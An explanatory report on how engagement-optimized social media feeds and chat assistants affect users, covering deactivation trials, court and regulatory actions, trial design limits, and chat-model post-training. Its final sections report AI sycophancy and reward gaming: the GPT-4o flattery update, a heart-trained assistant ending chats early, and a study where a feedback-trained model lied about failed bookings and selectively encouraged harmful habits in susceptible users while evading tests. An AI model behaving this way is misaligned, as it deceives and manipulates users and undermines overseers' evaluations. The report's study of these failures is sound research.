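*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment on habit and self-control with about 2,000 American Android users. The researchers paid one group for three weeks to spend less time on social media apps, YouTube and web browsers. The group's use stayed lower for weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Another group got a tool to limit their own future screen time, and their use fell by about 16%. Their choice to set limits suggests a self-control problem, because people with perfect self-control would have no reason to restrict themselves.

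The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In the tennis example, that is close to the row where one clip in three is overrun. Unlike the 16%, the 31% depends on the model's assumptions. It also covers everything that makes an app hard to put down, including messages from friends. People might struggle to close a chronological feed too, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking.

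If much Facebook use is unwanted, people should feel better when they stop. In Tromholt's *The Facebook Experiment* (2016), Danish users who gave up Facebook for a week reported greater life satisfaction than those who kept using it. In a larger trial, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. People also spent more time with family and friends, knew less about the news, and used Facebook less after the trial ended.

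The newest and largest of these trials took place before the 2020 election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues compared people who left for six weeks with people who left for only the first of those weeks. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. The Facebook figure would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The comparison group had also taken a week off, so the full effect of leaving could be somewhat larger. But participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better.

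These trials consistently found that leaving brings a small average improvement, but they removed the whole service, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding the algorithm. Trials that changed only the ranking offer less evidence of a benefit. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for instance, found no effect on well-being. The evidence that people use these apps more than they would like is much stronger than the evidence that the ranking makes them unhappy.

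### What people say they want from a feed

Researchers can also look for a gap between engagement and value by asking people about the posts themselves. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered comparison of Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The algorithm promoted emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

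In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X promotes posts that reflect what its users care about in life. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, chosen to resemble the population. Participants rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their For You feed, and a language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value.

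The researchers then estimated that posts from followed accounts were more likely to reach X's For You feed if they expressed rule-following, tradition or the security of society, and less likely if they were about caring, dependability or concern for humanity.

A rank correlation compares this with what users cared about. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated. The values in posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.30 with users' own values, so people mostly follow accounts that suit them. For the values X promoted, the correlation was −0.15. Users didn't notice the full extent of this mismatch. Both Democrats and Republicans thought the algorithm slightly favored their values.

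A correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it measures only what the algorithm adds. If a For You feed draws on accounts that match a user's values well, it could still reflect those values fairly well even when X picks somewhat worse-matched posts from them. The researchers also appear to have used one estimate per value for all users. If so, the result describes what X promotes in general more than what its software had learned about any one person.

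Epstein and colleagues think that replies explain the mismatch. They recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to during the next 24 hours:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People like and repost things they agree with, but they reply to things that annoy them. X has weighted a predicted reply much more heavily than a predicted like. If a Democrat argues with a post about traditional values, the software could treat the reply as a sign of interest and show the user more such posts, which would draw more arguments. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the study, users engage more with content they disagree with, but the finding in the paper could apply only to replies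 by Democrats.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say future work must test the mechanism causally. Their replication found the same gap between the parties, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04), so the mismatch may mainly affect Democrats.

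Other people's behavior may also contribute. Posts popular across X matched participants' values less well than the posts participants themselves liked and reposted. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suggested a reason: highly opinionated people interact more often and more intensely, so an algorithm that learns from everyone boosts what those people respond to.

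X has since changed how it treats replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, confirmed in response to the study that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that X had given replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts the month before, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the weights X published that August, the boost is an extra 15 points, not a fifteenfold increase. If Bier is right about the effect, it is better evidence for the reply explanation than the 65 replies, because X changed the suspected cause and the outcome changed too.

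### Why stated preferences can mislead as well

People value these services. In the 2018 trial, the median user wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. Users named their price in advance, so it is hard to dismiss as an impulse. The price may partly reflect a wish not to be absent while friends stay, but avoiding that absence is a real benefit to the user. The small gains in well-being from leaving are compatible with users valuing the service, since people may also want news, contact or entertainment that doesn't make them measurably happier.

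What people say about their values is also an imperfect guide to what they want to read. Few people will say in a survey that caring is unimportant. Someone who cares about nature may, for that reason, argue with a person who denies climate change and consider the time well spent. Such replies count as a mismatch in Epstein's data whether or not the user values them. Milli and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that users might still prefer divisive or hostile content after reflecting on it.

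Reordering posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility in the feed, but it may also have shown people more of their own side. Epstein has the same worry about feeds built around users' values, and called one that only ever echoes those values "a very scary and dark reality". Feeds built around values would also differ greatly from current ones. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values they wanted more of, and the resulting order of posts had no correlation with the order in their engagement feeds.

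The disagreement is partly about ethics, so more data won't settle it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. Without that assumption, the tennis fan's sixth clip is not a loss, because one of the fan's two selves wanted it. A platform that optimizes for clicks makes the opposite assumption, usually without defending it. Epstein and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm should follow the values of its designers, of the average user, or of each user separately.

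### What courts and regulators have relied on

In the United States, these questions reached juries in 2026, mostly in cases about children. A New Mexico jury found against Meta on March 24, and a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube the next day, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles plaintiff, KGM, claimed that she became addicted to social media as a child and that it worsened her mental health. The jury found the companies liable for designing addictive features, Newsday reports, and awarded $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). By mid-July both companies were appealing, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

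The largest case began in Oakland on August 18 and ended eight days later, when Meta agreed to settle with nearly all the states. The California Attorney General puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The deal does not include New Mexico, which had already won its own case, or Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms too weak, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

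Meta would have to set daily time limits for minors, block overnight use unless a parent allows it, stop notifications during school hours, and limit the display of "like" counts. An independent auditor would check compliance for five years. Meta would also share data from consenting users with a new research foundation that studies teenagers' well-being, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

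The states' case depended heavily on what Meta knew and what it told the public. They accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding this, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, faced questions about internal documents showing that Meta's lawyers had changed a report on teen safety, and that he denied this was a cover-up. The case settled before a verdict, so the jury never decided whether the features caused the harm. In the Los Angeles case, the jury did hold the companies responsible for harm to one young woman. That verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation trials, because those trials studied adults and severe harm to a few people would barely change an average.

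The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks their platforms create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalized recommender. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and its screen-time tools were easy to dismiss. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data and risk assessments, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioral addiction.

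TikTok called the European Commission's preliminary findings "categorically false", and its parent company could face a fine of up to 6% of global turnover (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis contestable. In November the Commission told TikTok to change its For You feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" that could expose children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

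The Commission wants Meta to make its recommenders "less engagement-oriented" and both companies to add effective screen-time breaks. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a break is an item with little value and little moreishness that leaves the user's wish for more content intact. Suppose breaks with no value or moreishness replace one clip in five at random. If the tennis fan's feed has a moreishness of 0.75, the average session shrinks from five items to four and its value doubles from 1 to 2. If the feed isn't moreish at all, the same breaks lower the average session's value from 4 to 3.5. The content of the break matters too, since the Chinese platform's celebrity sleep reminders increased late-night use.

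## What experiments on individual users cannot detect

In a trial, three months without the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on Facebook users' politics. This result sets an upper limit on the size of the effect, which depends mainly on how many people took part. The limit doesn't apply to effects that reach people through what others post, or to effects that built up before the trial began.

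### How small an effect a trial can find

Suppose a trial puts 5,000 people in each of two groups and measures an attitude in standard deviations. Even if the feed has no effect, the two averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of that difference is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5000} + \frac{1}{5000}} = 0.02 \text{ SD}$$

Researchers usually call a result significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is about 0.039 SD here. A true effect of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the estimate as to enlarge it. To pass 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

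$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.02 = 0.056 \text{ SD}$$

A trial of this size would detect a true effect of 0.03 SD only about one time in three. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 17,400 people per group. Yet when people are evenly split between two options, such as two candidates, an effect of 0.03 SD equals 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to decide a close election.

Researchers can detect smaller effects if they know how people answered before the trial. If earlier answers predict three-quarters of the variation in later ones, the standard error halves. This is probably how Nyhan and colleagues, who demoted like-minded sources on Facebook, could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD with 23,377 people. Without the earlier answers, the smallest detectable effect would have been about 0.037 SD. They had less precision on votes, where the smallest change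 they planned to detect was 1.6 percentage points.

Seven of the eight main estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. If anything, seeing less from like-minded sources made people's votes and opinions of candidates match their ideology slightly more closely. That eighth estimate was 0.056 SD, with a plausible range from 0.001 to 0.111.

### What an average can hide

An average effect of 0.03 SD could mean that everyone moved by 0.03 SD, which nobody would notice. It could also mean that one person in a hundred moved by 3 SD, from the middle of the population to beyond 99.8% of it, while the other 99 did not move.

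Researchers can sometimes tell these cases apart by counting people with extreme scores. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 7 of the 5,000 people in the comparison group will score at least 3 SD above the average. If one person in a hundred moved by 3 SD, the treated group would have about 32. But if only one in a thousand moved that far, it would have about 9, and chance could easily produce the difference between 7 and 9. Many survey scales also have too few points to record such a large move.

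Testing subgroups helps if researchers can guess who is susceptible. Nyhan and colleagues estimated 272 subgroup effects, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports a trial that cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. The cut had no measurable effect on belief in false claims or on polarization, even among those who had previously seen the most misinformation. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that a narrow fringe of users sees much of the false content online, so a large effect on a few people would most likely show up among these heavily exposed users.

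### How people who post adapt to the ranking

A trial changes what its participants see, but most of the posts come from people who write for the whole platform. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls ranking a "selection environment". People who post learn which messages spread, and their choices gradually change what is available to everyone. Both groups in a trial read posts written for the usual algorithm, so comparing the groups can't reveal how the algorithm affects what people post.

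The best-documented example is Facebook's 2018 reorganization of its feed around comments, reactions and reshares. The reporters Hagey and Horwitz quote an internal Facebook report in which one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had also shifted their policy positions.

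Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, also complained. He cited a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and animal articles had trouble reaching anyone. He wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

This is good evidence that people who post for a living pay attention to ranking, but weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed what they wrote. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behavior, and parties and publishers had reason to blame Facebook. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports an independent analysis of posts by major Polish parties, which found that a mix of positive and negative posts did well before 2018 and that negative messages became more likely to get many shares afterward.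 That supports the claim that the rewards changed, but other things also changed in those years. In the United States, researchers saw engagement shift toward Republican party pages in late 2018 but could not say whether the algorithm was responsible, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

Companies run into the same problem when they test their own products. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025), by Zheng and Zhao of the gaming company Roblox, describes a new thumbnail format launched in two phases. Tests before each launch found no significant effect, but key measures rose after the launches. They probably rose because creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format and the algorithm then learned from the extra clicks. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, though, and a before-and-after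 comparison can pick up other changes.

Creators' adaptation can also make a feed worse in a way that a trial would miss. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models an algorithm that shows viewers only their favorite category of post, regardless of quality. Viewers get the most relevant posts, but creators no longer gain anything from effort, so quality collapses. A short trial with a few viewers would detect the gain in relevance but end before quality fell.

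### How people affect one another

If researchers switch the tennis fan to a chronological feed, that feed will still contain posts that the fan's friends found through their own algorithmic feeds and shared. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that such spillovers probably pushed the estimates in the Meta trials toward zero.

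Suppose a calmer feed lowers a user's hostility by 0.02 SD, and having all of their friends on it lowers their hostility by another 0.06 SD. If researchers assign individuals at random, people in both groups will have about the same share of friends on the calmer feed. The friends' influence cancels out, and the trial finds an effect of 0.02 SD, although giving everyone the feed would lower hostility by 0.08 SD.

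In an experiment during the 2010 US congressional election, Facebook showed users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends, for a total more than five times the direct effect. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting.

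*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this problem at Kuaishou by testing the same changes, including a new video ranking meant to encourage sharing, in two simultaneous experiments. One assigned individual users at random, while the other assigned whole clusters of users who often interacted. The researchers had divided about 370 million people into 73,340 of these clusters.

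| Increase in | Individuals assigned | Clusters assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Videos shared | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| Share of users who shared anything | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Share of users who sent a message | 1.9% | 5.0% |

When the researchers assigned individuals to groups, only half of the shares that stayed within the experiment went to someone in the sender's own group, compared with 90% when they assigned clusters. People who receive a video often send one back, so much of the effect in the individual-level experiment spread to the comparison group.

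The individual test missed more than two-thirds of the effect on sharing. But sharing is unusually contagious, and political attitudes may spread much less. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also note that some feedback dampens or even reverses an effect, though they expect underestimates to be more common.

### Effects that built up over years

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare trials that take a feed away to asking longtime users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. On X, people who switched off the algorithm still had the accounts it had led them to follow in their feeds.

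Suppose an algorithmic feed moves an opinion by 0.01 standard deviations a month, and researchers remove the feed for three months from people who have used it for ten years.

| | Nothing fades | A tenth of the shift fades each month |
|---|---|---|
| Shift after ten years | 1.2 SD | 0.1 SD |
| Difference the trial finds | 0.03 SD | 0.027 SD |

The two cases produce almost identical trial results, but their long-run effects differ by a factor of 12. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how quickly the shift fades, which a trial lasting a few months can't measure well.

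Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of earlier use or effects that accumulate over years. They found no sign that the results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. But that finding is about how people responded when Facebook demoted like-minded sources, and people with ten years of accumulated influence might respond as little as people with two.

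### When a platform arrives in a whole community

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college, and admitted the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this gradual expansion to estimate what happens when almost everyone in a community joins at once. They combined Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health.

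The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook and subtracts the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. This removes permanent differences between colleges and any trend they all share. It assumes the two sets of colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook.

"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival at colleges raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which it equates to a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. The effect grew with longer exposure, at least over the first two and a half years. It was larger among students who might compare themselves unfavorably with others, such as those living off campus.

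Dean Eckles, a researcher who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, questions the comparison in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). Facebook reached elite universities first and community colleges late. Mental health was already worse at the first colleges, by about as much as the estimated effect, so it might have been changing differently there even without Facebook. When those colleges are excluded, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD and is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and colleagues reply that excluding them could make the estimate too low, since their students had used Facebook the longest and some evidence suggests the effect is larger for students at higher risk.

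Eckles nevertheless considers the approach promising because it captures the influence of friends' use. But it measures the effect of a whole platform, and early Facebook had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content for an algorithm to rank. If the estimate is right, a social network can harm mental health without a recommender system.

Other rollout studies have the same limitation. Braghieri and colleagues cite research linking the spread of Facebook and VK, a Russian social network, to more protests, and the spread of VK and Twitter to more hate crimes. A platform brings messaging, groups and new contacts along with any ranking, so comparing places with and without the platform can't separate the effects of ranking from those of the other features.

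The harm in the college study is only slightly larger than the benefit in the 2020 trial, where quitting Facebook improved an emotional index by 0.060 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the people, years and measures all differ, but it gives no sign that studying a whole community reveals an effect many times larger.

### How much to infer from missing effects

These limits explain why a trial could miss a large effect, but they aren't evidence that one exists. Spillovers multiply whatever effect there is, so an effect near zero would still be very small if they made it five times larger. Anyone who claims a large effect on society needs other evidence for it.

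Long-run trends provide little such evidence because they have many causes. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone responded to the reports about the 2018 change by pointing out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. He was defending his employer, but his point about timing is fair. Budak and colleagues also dispute that social media is a primary cause of polarization.

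Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic, and tracked their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to distinguish true claims from false ones. This is evidence against a large effect on individual users. The study would not detect a change that affected everyone, including people who don't use the platforms but hear the same politicians.

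### Designs that would settle more

Researchers could assign whole communities to different feeds, as Kuaishou did. In 2019, LinkedIn introduced a related method that groups connected users and assigns each group as a unit. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) develops this method to measure how a new feed affects creators. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that companies have long known how to run such tests. Meta's collaborations with academics nevertheless assigned users individually.

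Randomizing by cluster reduces precision because people in a cluster tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. If 5,000 people per group belong to clusters of 50, and cluster membership explains 2% of the variation in an attitude, the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect rises from 0.056 to 0.079 standard deviations. Kuaishou could offset much of this loss by adjusting for earlier behavior, but political surveys have far fewer participants.

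To detect whether creators adapt, Zheng and Zhao suggest raising the share of users on a new algorithm in stages, including one with half the users on each version. If the effect grows with the share, that would suggest that creators or other users are responding. Creators need time to notice the change, so each stage may have to last months.

Measuring long-run effects would require assigning people a feed when they first join and following them for years. A company could do this itself. On open platforms such as Bluesky, independent researchers can build and run their own feeds, apps and moderation tools without the company's cooperation. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to run experiments this way. Participants would still see posts from people outside the experiment, though, so researchers would have to recruit whole groups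 of friends to measure how friends influence one another.

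## Whether chat assistants are optimized in the same way

A feed can only show the tennis fan posts that already exist, while a chat assistant writes a new reply each time and so can produce whatever its training rewarded, on any subject the fan brings up. If companies train assistants on the same kinds of reactions that feeds learn from, the incentive to influence users could carry over to a much more flexible system. Meta and OpenAI have both published accounts of training chat models on user reactions.

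### The two loops compared

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Engineers then adjust its behavior in a stage called post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains the model on examples of good replies, has it write its own replies to many prompts, scores those replies, and makes the kinds that scored well more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

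Many of these signals come from a second model, called a reward model, which predicts human judgments. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each reply a score $r$ so that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The company sets the weight of each signal, much as X does for predicted likes and replies.

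| | Algorithmic feed | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Output | An order for existing posts | A new reply |
| Possible training data | Clicks, watch time, likes, replies | Ratings, choices between two replies, emoji reactions, whether the user keeps chatting |
| Quick adaptation to one user | Viewing history | The conversation so far and, in some products, memories of earlier ones |
| Slow adaptation to everyone | Retraining on logged behavior | Further post-training |
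| Choice of the next version | A/B tests | A/B tests, along with tests of skill and safety |

The largest difference in the training data is that a feed learns mostly from its users, while a chat company can pay people to judge replies by written guidelines. How closely an assistant resembles a feed therefore depends on what the company asks those judges to reward and how much weight it gives to users' reactions.

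### Meta's chat characters

People can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind these characters through 15 versions, with the stated goal of increasing engagement.

Meta measured engagement by breadth, which is how regularly people chat, and depth, which is how much they chat when they do. Paid annotators picked the more engaging of two replies. Meta trained a reward model on their choices, then trained the chat model to score well on that reward model. Meta then gave the new version to about 10% of users for a week and compared them with another 10% who had the current version.

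Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, which shows that optimizing a chat model for engagement works. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%, while Kuaishou's retention system improved its measures by less than one percent. This difference doesn't prove that chat is easier to optimize than video, because the characters were a new product with more room for improvement.

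Version 12 was the failure, because breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9% even though the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's about 71% of the time. The chat model had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model but that real users didn't care for. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% on the reward model as a warning.

Each training step improved one reply to a fixed conversation, so the training itself was myopic. But Meta chose between versions partly by how often people came back during the week, a weak form of the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied. Nothing in Meta's results suggests that the characters changed what users wanted.

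Some of the engagement probably came from real improvements. The share of replies that broke the instructions for a character fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions, and preachy replies became less common. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. That change is harder to judge, because users may enjoy a cheerful character without being better off for it.

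Nie and colleagues also tried to train on users' own reactions, including whether a user wrote back within ten minutes. They concluded that these signals were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the reward favored flattery. Users also skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a useful clarifying question, so the reward favored long answers. Meta used two of the signals, continuing the chat and giving a thumbs-up, but only to help select training examples.

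A conversation can also reinforce a habit by itself. In one test, the researchers hid emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model copied the style of earlier turns. The experiment tested only emojis, but if agreement spreads in the same way, an assistant that agrees with the tennis fan early in a conversation may agree more readily later.

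### Training on heart reactions

Meta has gone further with its general assistant, Meta AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of it trained to earn the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. The paper presents the method as an extension of how recommenders learn from clicks and likes.

They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. New users who gave hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. People who like the assistant will both give hearts and return, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Kuaishou trained its recommender directly on return visits, but Meta did not train a chat model that way in either of these projects. Han and colleagues list retention as a future target and warn that such long-term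 signals are hard to model.

The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to that prediction. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
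|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The training that produced those 28 extra hearts made the assistant's replies more cheerful in general, with more exclamation marks, and its safety scores fell somewhat. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

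Users often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so the version trained most heavily on hearts started ending conversations before users had finished, sometimes saying goodbye several times in a row. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

A feed optimized for watch time would not learn to send people away. Rewarding a chat assistant when users continue the chat would presumably train it to keep them there too, by asking another question or making it awkward to leave. But another reaction that also looks like approval can push an assistant in the opposite direction, so knowing that a company trains on user reactions isn't enough to tell whether its assistant is optimized the way a feed is.

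### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chat model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It became widely known through an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI began releasing on April 24, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

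In the longer account it published that week, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

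This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The explanation is more plausible because Nie and colleagues also found, at Meta, that thumbs-up data favored flattery.

A/B tests suggested that users liked OpenAI's GPT-4o update, and the automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought that the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI chose to follow the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

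Feed companies face the same choice whenever a ranking change increases engagement but worries the people who review the results. OpenAI reversed its decision within days and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block future releases even if the A/B tests look good. It probably helped that sycophancy was easy to see, since users can read a flattering answer and show it to others. Hardly anyone can tell from their own feed that the ranking system has started giving more weight to replies.

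### An earlier warning from simulated users

A few months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what could happen if a company trained a chat model on user ratings alone (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used a small, safety-trained model from 2024 and had other language models play the users.

The model learned to say whatever got a good rating. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and it encouraged harmful habits when users wanted encouragement. In one setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users responsive to such encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from what they had said about themselves and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. Safety training or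 data filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

As with Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, the result depends on how the researchers simulated users' responses. Williams and colleagues describe one of their settings as unrealistic. The descriptions of susceptible users were also written to suggest gullibility or dependence, which made these users easier to identify than real people would be.

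Han and colleagues' later experiment used real users, and its visible side effects were far milder. But they looked mostly at averages and read samples of conversations. These methods could easily miss a behavior that appeared with only one user in 50, and the team didn't report looking for one. Meta also kept helpfulness and safety in the reward, and this difference between the two experiments may matter more than the source of the ratings.

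### How sycophancy affects people

Suppose the tennis fan skips a doubles match without warning, quarrels with their partner, and asks an assistant who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations like this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On ordinary requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They endorsed harmful or dishonest acts 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often" than humans, appears to be the average of these gaps in percentage points. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama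 3, which newer models have replaced, so current rates may be quite different.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chat model for eight turns. Half got a model instructed to side with them, and the other half got one that did not side with them.

| Outcome after the chat | Effect of the sycophantic model |
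|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again for such questions | +13% |

If the groups were equal in size, the first effect is about 0.6 standard deviations and the second about 0.26. Both are large compared with the effects of feeds on attitudes, which were rarely much above 0.1 SD. But Cheng and colleagues questioned people immediately after the conversation, about the conflict they had just discussed. They didn't check whether anyone apologized, or whether the effect lasted until the next day.

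The comparison group talked to a non-sycophantic model that disapproved of what they had done. No group talked to a neutral model, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from the critical model making people more willing to apologize. The experiment also can't show how either group compares with people who talked to no one.

The other two experiments used imaginary conflicts and tested possible remedies. Neither a machine-like style nor telling participants that the advice came from an AI reduced its effect on their judgments. People who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

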